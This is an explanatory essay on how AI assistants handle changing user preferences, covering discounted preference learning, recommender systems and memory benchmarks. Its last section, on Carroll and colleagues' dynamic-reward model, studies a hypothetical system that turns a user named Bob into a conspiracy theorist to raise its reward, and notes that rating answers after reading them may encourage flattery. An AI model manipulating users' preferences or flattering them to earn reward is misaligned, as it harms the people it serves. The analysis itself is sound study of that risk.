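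An assistant must also act before the history is complete. Sheng and colleagues' method works on finished records, and they report that an early version suited to real-time use predicted about as well but produced rewards that were harder to interpret. During month 19, an assistant would have to rely on probabilities. Suppose it gives a 10 per cent chance that study is still her goal. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 0.1 × 1.39 − 0.9 × 1.39, or about −1.11. It would get the same figure if it were certain she had given up studying but thought her old goal deserved a tenth of the total weight. Further evenings of band practice should shrink the 10 per cent towards zero if it expresses doubt about what she wants now, but they are no reason to reduce it if it is the weight her old goal deserves.

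## How learning from dated choices discounts the old ones

An assistant that only has to serve a person's present preferences can fit one reward function to her choices and give the recent ones more weight. It doesn't need a full history of what she used to want. Standard preference learning doesn't weight choices by recency, because its equations don't include when each choice was made.

### Every choice counts the same

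Developers of language models often use a form of preference learning known as direct preference optimisation, or DPO. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and training makes the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. DPO doesn't fit a separate reward function first. It derives one from the model's own probabilities:

r(x, a) = τ · log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) + τ · log Z(x)

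Here π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives response a to prompt x, and π_ref(a|x) is the probability before this training. A larger τ keeps the trained model closer to its starting point. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. A response therefore has a high reward if training has made it much more likely. The Bradley–Terry rule turns these rewards into a probability for each recorded choice, and training minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities.

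Suppose a user preferred the shorter of two answers 80 times, then changed her mind and preferred the longer one 20 times. Like the pooled fit to the log, DPO wrongly estimates that she prefers short answers 80 per cent of the time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that such a method treats changes in preferences as label noise, meaning mistakes in the data. Here it would treat the last 20 choices as mistakes, although they are the only ones that show what she wants now.

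### Adding a date

Son and colleagues begin by letting the reward depend on the time t of the choice:

P(a over a′ at time t) = σ( r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t) )

where σ is the logistic function. This is the dynamic Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have also used for sports tournaments, since teams get better and worse. Fitting a separate reward function for every time would leave very little data for each. Son and colleagues only want the reward function for the present time, T, so they use that one to explain all the choices and give the older choices less weight:

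L(r) = Σ −γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ( r(x, a, T) − r(x, a′, T) )

Here γ is the discount factor, and choices from the latest step have a weight of 1. As γ approaches 1, the weights become equal and the formula turns back into the standard one. Replacing r with the reward that DPO derives from the model gives non-stationary direct preference optimisation, or NS-DPO. During training, each choice then pushes the model by an amount proportional to

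γ^(T − t − 1) · σ(−h)

where h is the model's current reward for the chosen response minus its reward for the rejected one. A choice has a large effect if it is recent and the model currently predicts it wrongly.

If the user in the example made one choice per step and γ is 0.95, her last 20 choices have about 65 per cent of the total weight, although they are 20 per cent of the record, so the best fit now favours long answers.

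A sliding window is a cruder way to favour recent choices, giving full weight to everything in the last w steps and none to anything earlier. A window of 20 steps would contain only this user's recent choices of long answers, but one of 50 would also include 30 older choices of short answers, and the system would wrongly infer that she prefers short ones. A window also discards evidence about anything she hasn't made a choice about lately, whereas discounting keeps some weight on every past choice.

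### How fast to discount

To find a good discount factor γ, Son and colleagues study the trained model's regret, which is how much less reward it earns on average, by the person's present standards, than the best possible model would. They separate the error in its estimate of her preferences into a learning part, caused by having too few choices, and a tracking part, caused by using out-of-date ones. A lower γ reduces the tracking error but also leaves less usable data. With a γ of 0.95, the weights of even an endless record add up to 20 steps' worth of choices.

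The right balance depends on how much the person changes. Suppose a list of d numbers, θₜ, describes her preferences at time t. The *drift budget* B is an upper limit on the total distance that this list moves:

Σ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ ≤ B

She can use up the budget in one jump or in many small steps. For example, if her preferences form a vector of length 1 and she reverses all of them overnight, she uses a budget of 2. The theorem then sets

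γ = 1 − √( B / (dT) )

With B = 2, d = 8 and T = 100, B/(dT) is 0.0025, its square root is 0.05, and γ is 0.95. A choice loses half its weight after log 0.5 / log 0.95 ≈ 13.5 steps. With a budget of B = 8, γ would be 0.90 and the half-life about 6.6 steps.

With this discount factor, the regret after n choices is, with high probability and leaving out logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

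d · √B · n^(−1/4)

The bound doubles if the drift budget B quadruples, and halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. For methods that can assume fixed preferences, the usual bound falls as n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. The theorem assumes that the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of steps. If a person's preferences keep changing at a steady rate, B grows in the same proportion, and √B grows faster than n^(−1/4) shrinks. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that more data will bring the regret down to zero.

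It also requires the designer to know B, and few designers could say in advance how much a user will change. Even a correct budget doesn't account for when the change happens. A reversal at step 10 and one at step 90 have the same budget and therefore the same discount factor, although the assistant has about ninety steps of relevant choices in the first case and about ten in the second.

### Tests on simulated changes

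In their simplest experiment, Son and colleagues simulated choices among 16 options by someone whose preferences consisted of eight numbers. She made 20 choices in each of 100 steps. Her preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, turned gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed. They moved a total distance of about 3.14, for which the theorem's formula gives a γ of about 0.94. The exact value hardly mattered, since NS-DPO predicted more than 80 per cent of her choices at step 101 for every γ between 0.5 and 0.97. Standard DPO did clearly worse. Sliding windows did best at about 33 steps, the length of the final stable period. Longer windows included conflicting choices, and a ten-step window slowed training.

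The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on surveys about global issues. They simulated drift by shifting gradually from American answers to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. On new questions, NS-DPO predicted the final country's preferences more than 60 per cent of the time, against about 55 per cent for methods that ignore dates. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the improvement is larger than it looks, but neither result is impressive. Adding the date to each prompt, without giving older answers less weight, made no meaningful difference.

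In other experiments, one reward model (an AI model that scores responses) labelled the choices before a certain step and another labelled those after it. NS-DPO was ahead by as much as 20 percentage points when the two reward models labelled nearly all the pairs differently and the switch came late. When the reward models differed on 70 per cent of the pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well, as they did when nothing changed. In a test where the labels shifted gradually between rewarding helpfulness and safety, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points.

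None of these experiments involved a real person changing her mind. They simulated change by switching from the average American answer to the average German one, which no person does, or by switching reward models, which replaces the judge altogether. People who change their minds about one thing usually keep most of their other preferences, and in the experiments, discounting helped least when most preferences stayed the same.

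In the tests on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues also set the discount factor using the step c at which they had made the preferences change:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − c)

This formula sets γ to 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. In both cases, every choice from before the change has a weight below 0.01. An assistant could not set γ this way, because it would need to know when the person changed. The other language-model experiments used a fixed γ of 0.95, so the advantage of discounting doesn't depend on this formula, though the formula may affect how large the advantage is in these tests.

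### Discounting the log

If the assistant multiplies the weight of the woman's choices in the invented log by γ for each month before month 24, it gets these estimates of how often she now chooses study:

| Monthly discount factor | Share of weight on months 19–24 | Estimated chance of study | Plan for month 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 65% | Study |
| 0.95 | 37% | 58% | Study |
| 0.90 | 51% | 49% | Band practice, barely |
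| 0.80 | 74% | 36% | Band practice |
| 0.60 | 95% | 23% | Band practice |

The plan switches from study to band practice when the discount factor falls below about 0.903. With a factor of 0.95, the assistant would need just over nine months of her new habits before it planned band practice, and with 0.8 it would need just over three. Without any discount it would need eighteen. A sliding window would favour study if it covered more than the last twelve months and band practice if it covered fewer.

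A discount factor is meaningless unless we know what counts as a step. She makes ten choices a month, so a factor of 0.95 per choice amounts to about 0.6 per month. If an engineer read that 0.95 worked well and applied it per month instead, her old choices would keep too much weight, and the system would plan evenings of study for her after she had largely given them up.

### Half a million film-raters

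Engineers who build recommendation systems for films and products have faced the same choice for much longer. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films over six years. He tried discounting old ratings exponentially at various rates, using both of the main recommendation methods of the time. Predictions improved as he weakened the discount and were best with no discount.

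Koren found that people's tastes did change, as did what they meant by three stars. But many of their old preferences persisted, and old ratings also contained patterns that held across customers and films. If thousands of people liked the same two films in the same week, a system can learn that the films are alike even if their tastes have since changed. Discounting old ratings removed some noise but also discarded too much useful information.

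His alternative was to keep every rating and model what had changed. The simplest version predicts a rating from the average of all ratings plus adjustments for the customer and the film. If the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, the prediction for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9. Koren then divided the customer's adjustment into three parts:

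bᵤ(t) = bᵤ + αᵤ · devᵤ(t) + bᵤ,ₜ

The first part is Joe's lasting tendency. The second changes gradually as t moves away from the average date of his ratings. The third applies only to a single day, when he might be in a bad mood or someone else might be using his account. Koren divided each customer's tastes, such as a liking for comedies, in the same way.

The single-day part reduced the error most among these simple adjustments. Allowing for slow changes in both films and customers cut the typical error from 0.980 to 0.973 stars, and adding the single-day part cut it to 0.961. This is a reason for caution about favouring recent choices, because the latest day's choices may reflect that day more than the person. The full model, which also included changing tastes, had an error of 0.880 stars, compared with 0.891 for the same model without changes over time. Other researchers had noticed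 such effects in the Netflix data but struggled to use them. Charles Elkan, a judge of the Netflix Prize, told Communications of the ACM that Koren's was the first paper to model them well.

Koren did use a discount in one of his methods, which predicts a customer's rating from her earlier ones and gives older ones less weight, at a rate learned separately for each customer. But he argued against discounting the errors that the method tries to reduce during training, which is the kind of discount NS-DPO uses. A customer's old ratings can then have little influence on what the system recommends to her today but still count fully when it learns how films relate to one another.

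Koren's results can be reconciled with those of Son and colleagues. Discounting helped Son and colleagues most when nearly all the old labels had become wrong, whereas Netflix customers still liked much of what they used to like. Old ratings in Koren's data also helped to predict other people's choices, a use they would not have for an assistant with only one user.

### What recent recommenders keep

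Recent systems still differ in how much of the past they use. Chakrabarty and Pal (2026), in *Is Sliding Window All You Need?*, reproduced a training method from Netflix in which the window moves back through a customer's history, so that the system also learns from old interactions. On data from an online shop, this raised the share of next items the system found by about 6 per cent, but training took about five times as long. The original study got its best results from a mixture that favoured recent interactions. Chakrabarty and Pal think the right choice depends partly on how quickly customers' intentions change. *History-Conditioned Joint-Prefix Alignment for Generative Recommendation* (2026) combines the two main approaches by discounting the older items within a window of recent ones.

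At the shopping company Shopify, the discount depends on what the customer did. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drops clicks after 30 days, and favourites and items added to a cart after 90, but keeps purchases of any age. The share of customers' next purchases that appeared among 50 recommendations rose from 28.8 to 29.5 per cent, but the team had also added training data about first-time purchases, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the cut-offs.

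*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) argues against any rule that forgets everything at the same rate. Someone who used to want concise answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. If the system discounts all her old choices, it has to learn again that she cares about accuracy. The paper's method chooses among responses from 21 language models and tracks its confidence about each aspect of a user's taste. When a rating differs from its prediction, it becomes less confident only about the aspects involved in the mistake, and tries out other responses there. The method beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points, although this paper also simulated the changes in preference.

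An assistant could learn from both approaches. Suppose the woman in the log said in month 1 that she wanted to be a doctor. With a monthly factor of 0.8, the remark has about 0.6 per cent of its original weight by the end of month 24, whether or not she still wants to be one. People reveal their tastes every day but may mention their largest ambitions only once, so discounting by the age of the record takes the most weight from the desires they have least reason to repeat. The assistant should instead treat the remark as Shopify treats a purchase, and keep it until something suggests that she has changed her mind about medicine in particular.

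### What the discount factor measures

Designers usually choose a discount factor by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts choices they have held back. *Beyond the Beam* (2026), which presents another recommendation method, compared no discount with one that multiplies an item's weight by about 0.82 for each later item. The discount worked better for beauty products and tools, but no discount worked better for toys. With these settings, a lipstick chosen ten items ago keeps about 14 per cent of its weight, while a toy chosen ten items ago keeps all of it. This difference doesn't show that people's past desires for toys have a stronger moral claim than their past desires for lipstick.

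*MemRec* (2026) has an even larger difference between its rules, which a language model wrote. A choice of book keeps its full weight for a year and about 45 per cent of it after 400 days. A choice of film or television programme keeps less than 0.01 per cent after the same time. The stated reasons are that tastes in books are stable and tastes in films are volatile. Koren's results give some reason to doubt the claim about films, but both claims are about prediction.

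We can see more directly from the log why such a number can't measure what an old desire is worth. Suppose the designer chooses the monthly factor that minimises the expected squared error in the assistant's estimate of how often the woman now chooses study.

| When the designer chooses | Best monthly factor | Weight of a year-old choice |
|---|---|---|
| End of month 18 | 1 | 100% |
| End of month 24 | About 0.6 | 0.2% |
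| End of month 36, if she keeps preferring band practice | About 0.8 | 7% |

Before she changes, old choices are as informative as new ones. Soon after the change they are misleading, so the best factor drops sharply. A year later the assistant has plenty of choices from after the change and can discount older choices less. If these weights measured the claims of her past desires, a desire from a year ago would lose nearly all its claim between months 18 and 24 and then recover some of it by month 36. Someone who thinks past desires count would need a moral reason for that drop and recovery, but the weights change here only for statistical reasons.

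The experiments couldn't have supported giving weight to past desires, because they score methods on how well they predict present preferences. A method that deliberately gave some weight to what people used to want would score lower. Son and colleagues compare their aim to one of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues describe, in which one reward function has priority over the others, and say that they treat present preferences as the most important.

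A designer who does want past desires to count would do better to estimate each period separately than to set γ close to 1, which would blend the woman's old and new preferences much as the pooled fit does. Son and colleagues mention that their method could be adapted to estimate preferences at an earlier date by discounting choices on both sides of it. With a factor of 0.8 centred on month 9, the assistant would estimate that the woman chose study 77 per cent of the time, close to the true 80. The designer could then choose how to weight the two reward functions.

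Discounting old choices keeps them on record, so a designer who later changes her mind about how much past desires should count can still use those records. Deleting everything outside a sliding window removes that option, even if the engineer who chose the window only wanted to improve next week's predictions.

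## Whether assistants with long memories follow a changed preference

Discounting needs dated choices that a program can count, but an assistant built on a language model mostly stores its user's preferences as text. It may have access to every past conversation or only to its own notes. A sentence such as "I want to be a doctor" doesn't automatically lose weight as it ages, so the assistant has to judge whether it still holds. Often the only evidence is a remark about something else. If the woman in the log mentions that she sold her biology textbooks to buy an amplifier, she has said nothing about medicine, but a friend would probably infer that she no longer wants to be a doctor.

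### Histories built from their changes

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models draw conclusions of this kind. Real conversations rarely show when a preference changed, so the researchers decided on the changes first and generated the conversations from them.

A program keeps a set of linked preferences for each of 360 simulated users. For example, a preference about diet affects the choice of restaurants. Over six months, each life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing what the user wants. When it does, a language model invents one event that would plausibly alter two to five linked preferences, and picks a clearly different value for each. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without saying what she now prefers. Later conversations may or may not reveal the new preference. A full history averages about 163,000 tokens (words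 or pieces of words), roughly the length of a 400-page book.

One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she tells the assistant that she likes to be comforted with stories and images. By late November, after a fire at her restaurant and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, the day before a radio debate, she asks for a jolt of confidence, and the model under test must choose among five replies. The correct one gives her three steps for the next day. Another has her imagine walking to City Hall at dawn, which would have suited her in September. The other three offer questions, quick tips or sympathy.

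On an ordinary memory test, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model forgot what Mei Ling said or remembered it and failed to revise it. Li and colleagues therefore include the old preference among the replies whenever the user had stated a preference that later changed. If a model's mistakes were unrelated to the old preference, they should be spread evenly across the four wrong replies, so a quarter of them would be the outdated one. This baseline is only approximate, because a language model generated the other wrong preferences to contrast as much as possible, and models may choose them less often for reasons unrelated to the user's past.

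### Why many models scored below chance

The researchers also wanted questions that a model could not answer without the history, so they showed each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five chose wrongly. This left 4,245 of the 45,006 candidates, or 9.4 per cent. Five models guessing independently at random would all be wrong about 33 per cent of the time, so these five must often have worked out the right reply from what they could see.

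In the questions that passed the filter, the reply that seems most natural is usually wrong. A model that ignores the history and picks whatever suits the moment can therefore score below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, as ten of the 25 models in the main test did. When the researchers relaxed the filter to admit questions that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy rose by about 12 points. Because scores depend heavily on the filter, comparisons between changed and unchanged preferences are more informative than a score alone.

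The 25 models answered 26.3 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 52.8 per cent. They scored an average of 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly. Every model showed both differences.

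But the differences are small. The second difference is about three extra outdated replies per hundred questions about changed preferences. The models also got about 72 per cent of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so a failure to notice change doesn't explain most of their errors.

The excess of outdated replies comes almost entirely from one part of the benchmark. Li and colleagues used three language models to generate the histories. The outdated reply made up 38.2 per cent of errors on the histories from OpenAI's o3, but 25.7 and 24.6 per cent on those from the other two models, about what an even spread would produce. The evidence that models favour old preferences therefore depends on something about o3's histories. The accuracy gap was between 2.5 and 2.9 points for all three generators, so it does not depend on o3's histories.

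The problem persisted with shorter histories. When the user had last expressed the preference in the two weeks before the question, the accuracy gap widened to 5.7 points, and nearly half of the errors on changed preferences were outdated replies. However, only 233 of the 1,778 questions in that test concerned a changed preference.

### One added sentence

Li and colleagues also gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. With the full history, Astra answered 28.5 per cent correctly and Argon 63.5 per cent. The researchers then kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the life event or expressed the new preference. This cut a typical history to about 5,300 tokens, but the models did no better, scoring 27.0 and 58.0 per cent. Finally, the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated her new preference.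 Astra's score rose by 22 points and Argon's by 11.

This is the paper's best evidence that models can be given all the relevant text and still fail to infer a change. The evidence is stronger for Astra than for Argon, because when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox as a control, Argon's score rose by 4.6 points and Astra's hardly moved. Astra still got about half the questions wrong after the user had said exactly what she wanted, so some of the difficulty must lie in recognising which reply expresses a given preference. When the two models read one reply at a time and named the preference behind it, each matched the researchers' record about 82 per cent of the time.

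A model can be faulted for missing a change only if the change follows from the event. To check that it does, the researchers showed each of 60 questions to three people, along with the old preference and what the user had said about the event. The majority picked the intended new preference for 86.7 per cent of the questions. That is reassuring, although people who see a single preference beside a single event may guess that the event altered the preference, a hint that a model reading six months of conversation doesn't get.

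Many assistants search the history for passages relevant to the user's request instead of reading all of it. Li and colleagues gave five models only the ten turns that best matched the question by wording, the ten that best matched it by meaning, or the ten most recent. All three methods lowered every model's score on changed preferences. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 52.1 per cent to between 40 and 43 per cent. Matching by wording retrieved the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of the questions, while ten turns drawn at random would have retrieved it for 22.1 per cent. Matching by wording can miss the event because the request may share few words with it, as when a user who has described a fire later asks for confidence before a debate.

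Taking notes didn't help either. Astra and Argon each made notes from the relevant conversations and were told to record any changed preference and the reason for it. Answering from these notes, Astra scored 21.5 per cent and Argon 42.0 per cent, both lower than when they read the conversations themselves.

### How often life events change what people want

To set the rate of change in their simulation, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart, each time rating 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the six again.

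The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5 per cent met this standard (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9). The share would rise to 45.7 per cent if the threshold were two points and fall to 6.6 per cent if it were four.

These are simple differences between two ratings, so they include unsteady answers, like those in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, as well as real change. Suppose no event changed anyone's preferences, but each rating had a 13 per cent chance of moving by three or more points at random. The chance that at least two of six would do so is

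1 − 0.87⁶ − 6 × 0.13 × 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.18

which is as high as the share that the study found. Random errors with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points in each rating would be enough to produce this. The real figure for noise may well be lower, and people did choose preferences that they expected the event to affect. But 17.5 per cent is better read as a rough upper estimate of how often planned events cause shifts of this kind. The dataset could narrow it down, because participants also reported when a plan had fallen through. If the ratings linked to cancelled plans moved nearly as much, the events were not responsible for most of the movement.

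The sample also limits the estimate. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and about 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. The estimate probably also misses changes in preference that follow events such as a bereavement or a redundancy, which people don't plan two weeks ahead.

Even taken at face value, the figure is a reason for caution about inferring changes. In the events that met the standard, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved. A particular preference that someone links to a planned event therefore has about an 8 per cent chance (0.175 × 2.61/6) of shifting in this way. An assistant that knows only that the event took place should usually expect the old preference to hold. The simulated events are more informative, because a language model invented each one to explain a particular change. But a system trained to do well on such questions might learn to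 infer a new preference whenever someone starts a new job.

### What other tests count as a change

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of conflicts between old and new information that the user never points out. In its main example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions that he broke his leg playing basketball. Each of the 400 scenarios comes with three questions. One is whether the old information still holds. Another assumes that it does, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan for a bike that the user supposedly rides every day, and the model should object. The last requests something practical, such as a commuting plan, without mentioning either fact. The best model tested got 55.2 per cent right overall.

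The injured cyclist probably still likes his bike, and his desire to cycle is a present one that he can't satisfy for a few weeks. Chao and colleagues rightly say that the injury undermines the old memory in the near term, but an assistant that deleted the memory would have no record of his cycling once his leg had healed. Other examples require bolder inferences. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in her boot during a spell of dry heat, and the expected conclusion is that she has moved away, though she might just be visiting her parents.

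In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), Uddin, Shubham and colleagues present Memora, in which simulated users add, revise and delete information over weeks or months. A three-month history contains about 1,170 such operations on average, and more than a third of them are revisions or deletions. If a user has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films, for example, the assistant should recommend something else. Their score penalises obsolete information:

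score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, F is the share of obsolete facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of marking criteria that concern obsolete facts. Suppose an answer should include three current facts and leave out two obsolete ones. If it includes all three but also uses one obsolete fact, it scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. Uddin and colleagues found that models frequently reused invalid memories and that specialised memory systems helped only a little.

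*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICF-Bench, which uses about 2,000 dialogues to test whether a model can disregard interfering information while keeping what is useful. Models struggled when they had to forget something but did well otherwise. According to Li and colleagues, the updates in ICF-Bench are explicit reversals of earlier preferences. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks. One of them, PersonaMem-Evo, has preferences that change several times in succession, and the other two concern software. Agents averaged 39.6 per cent across all three.

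| Test | How the change appears | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench, by Li and colleagues | The user mentions a life event | Choose the reply that fits the new preference |
| STALE, by Chao and colleagues | A later fact conflicts with an earlier one | Notice, object to a false premise, and act accordingly |
| Memora, by Uddin and colleagues | Users revise and delete information many times | Use what is current and leave out what is obsolete |
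| ICF-Bench, by Qian and colleagues | The user reverses an earlier preference explicitly | Disregard the earlier preference |
| PersonaMem-Evo, by Xu and colleagues | Preferences change in a chain | Follow the sequence of changes |

The scores are not comparable across tests, because each test has its own questions and its own way of making them hard. STALE and HorizonBench come closest to the situation of the woman who sold her textbooks, but neither mainly tests whether an assistant can recognise that it doesn't know. *MEME*, by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, includes a test of this ability, which checks whether a system notices that a previously correct answer has become uncertain.

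### Overwriting, dating and linking

How an assistant stores a change limits what it can do later. The simplest design keeps only the latest version, so if the woman in the log says she wants to play in a band, "wants to be a doctor" disappears. Xu and colleagues found that agents with memories of this kind fail when an earlier state still applies somewhere. In one of their examples, a new permissions rule overwrites an old one that users of an earlier software release still need.

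Some systems blend old and new preferences instead. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, average a short sliding window with an exponentially discounted record of the whole past. They treat a large difference between the two as a sign that the user may have changed. If the woman kept preferring the band, a three-month window and a monthly discount factor of 0.9 would give a difference for her choices of study of zero in month 18, about 44 percentage points in month 21, 32 in month 24 and 9 by month 36. The sign works well here, and it fades as her new habits become normal. The blend is less useful, because with equal weight on the two averages it would put her chance of choosing study at 36 per cent in month 24, when the true figure is 20.

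Sun and colleagues apply the method to the style of replies, such as their tone and length. They measure length from the assistant's own replies, so a user who puts up with long answers appears to like them. They report that the method improves several memory systems on a test of long conversations, but its questions test recalling and combining facts, so the improvement is weak evidence that the systems follow a changed preference.

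Another option is to keep old versions of memories. Xu and colleagues add a history of changes to an ordinary memory. Each entry records the memory before and after a change, along with the reason and evidence for it. The assistant uses the latest version by default and consults the history when a question depends on an earlier one. This raised average accuracy by 1.5 per cent on their benchmarks, and by 3.7 per cent when the agent had to get a whole chain of related tasks right. *PACMI* (2026) likewise recommends keeping stale memories as historical records, while tracking which other memories depend on them. For example, if the woman has given up medicine, an assistant should also reconsider its plan to remind her about the entrance exam.

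Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, go further and keep the conversations themselves. As they joined conversations into longer ones, Mem0, a widely used system, retained fewer notes and answered less accurately. Their alternative, which divides the original text by topic and searches it, beat all seven competitors on two benchmarks. This fits the poor results that Li and colleagues got from notes. But keeping the original text is not enough, since Astra and Argon missed changes even when given all the relevant conversations.

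*TRANSMEM* (2026) stores changes as records that can be retrieved. The system sorts messages by topic and sets aside those that fit a familiar topic but introduce something new. Once it has enough of them, a language model compares them with older facts to detect any shift. The system then stores the old state, the new state, the reason for the shift and the date the new state began. To answer a question, it first finds relevant facts and then follows the stored changes connected to them. For example, a search that finds that a woman used to study every evening can lead to the record that a band replaced her studies, even if the question mentions neither.

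With both a smaller and a larger language model, this approach had the best overall score on PersonaMem, a benchmark of long histories with changing preferences. For histories of about 128,000 tokens, it scored 48.0 per cent with the smaller model and 64.7 with the larger, while its best competitors scored 46.3 and 61.6. On questions about the user's latest preference, it was only 0.15 points ahead of plain text search with the smaller model and 1.3 points behind a rival system called Zep with the larger. Most of the improvement came from other questions, such as those where the assistant had to apply a preference to a new situation, on which it led the best competitor by about five points with either model.

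The stored reason could be more valuable than these scores indicate. On Parfit's view, it matters whether someone gave up an aim because she came to think it worthless or because she became absorbed in something else, and recording the reason could preserve that difference. But a language model might supply a reason the person never gave. If the woman never explained why she stopped studying, a record that she "chose music over medicine" would be a guess, and the assistant might later treat it as something she had said.

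### When the old preference is the right one

In these tests, advice and recommendations are correct when they are based on the user's current preference. Li and colleagues build this into their definition of the user's reward, which depends on the past only through her present state. This seems harmless for most of their questions. Mei Ling liked stories in September because they comforted her then, and she has no complaint if the assistant gives her a plan in December. Nearly everyone who thinks past desires count would set such tastes aside, because she wanted them satisfied only for as long as she had them.

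The assumption fails for some requests. Suppose a novelist tells her assistant that she loves long, ornate sentences, and writes most of a book in them. Three years later she likes only plain prose, but asks the assistant to draft the last chapter of the old book. She would want it in the style she used to love. This is also a current preference, since she now wants an ornate chapter for this particular book, but the assistant can satisfy it only if it has kept a record of her old taste and doesn't treat that taste as an error. An assistant that had learned always to prefer the latest taste would write the chapter in the wrong style. It would also fail people who ask it to hold them to an earlier instruction.

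A more serious conflict arises over desires the person no longer endorses at all. Suppose a designer believes that an unconditional wish to be a doctor still counts after it has gone, and builds an assistant that gives it some weight. If the assistant suggested that the woman spend her savings on a course of study, the benchmarks would mark the suggestion as a failure to update, even though the assistant might have correctly identified her present preference for the band. To distinguish an assistant that missed the change from one that still gives the old wish weight, a test would have to ask separately what the user wants now and what the assistant should do.

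## Whose desires count when the system changes the person

An assistant that plans someone's evenings for two years may affect what she wants. Suppose it recommended the band to the woman in the log in month 18, and she now loves band practice because of that recommendation. An assistant trained to satisfy her can succeed by meeting the desires she already has or by changing them into ones that are easier to meet.

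### Actions that change the reward function

Carroll and colleagues model this by extending the Markov decision process, the standard description of a decision problem in reinforcement learning. In the standard version, a system's actions change the world and a fixed reward function scores each step. In their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, actions can also change the person. Let sₜ be the state of the world at step t, aₜ the system's action and θₜ the person's state of mind. What happens next depends on all three:

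P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each state of mind θ has its own reward function, R(θ, s, a). Since θ includes beliefs and moods as well as desires, it can change without changing what the person wants.

The designer has to decide which state of mind should score each step. Over H steps, three simple choices are

initial reward = Σ R(θ₀, sₜ, aₜ)

real-time reward = Σ R(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

final reward = Σ R(θ_H, sₜ, aₜ)

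Initial reward at first serves the person's present desires, including those about the future, but once she changes, it serves only her past ones. Real-time reward counts the same desires a concurrentist would, those the person holds at the time they are satisfied. Final reward may appeal to people who think we judge our lives best in retrospect.

Carroll and colleagues think that common training methods already approximate these objectives. A recommendation system that maximises clicks over a long period resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare answers after reading them, which resembles final reward and may encourage flattery. Learning a reward function once and then training a system on long simulated conversations comes closer to initial reward. These matches are loose, partly because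 they assume that the system can infer a person's state of mind from the interaction, and partly because the people who rate a chatbot's answers are usually not its users.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking the theories, and rates seeing them −100 and not seeing them 10. If the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates seeing them 100 and not seeing them −100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his original state of mind. The table gives the totals over ten steps.

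| Objective | Bob's initial state of mind | Never show the material | Always show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Original | +100 | −1,000 |
| Initial reward | Conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| Real-time reward | Original | +100 | +800 |
| Final reward | Original | +100 | +1,000 |

A system that maximises real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because nine steps at 100 easily outweigh the initial −100. With only two steps, converting him would total 0 and leaving him alone would total 20, so conversion gives the higher reward only with three or more steps. Under final reward, conversion gives the higher reward even with a single step, because the Bob who scores that step is already a conspiracy theorist.

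Optimizing Bob's initial reward protects him if he starts out disliking the material. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and would convert him back if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because a system that has kept him in one state of mind will get the same answers each time.

Diana's case suggests that designers should sometimes count preferences a system has induced. She is tired, on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does so anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad of the nudges. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob, so anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone must rely on something the numbers don't include, such as whether the change involved false beliefs.

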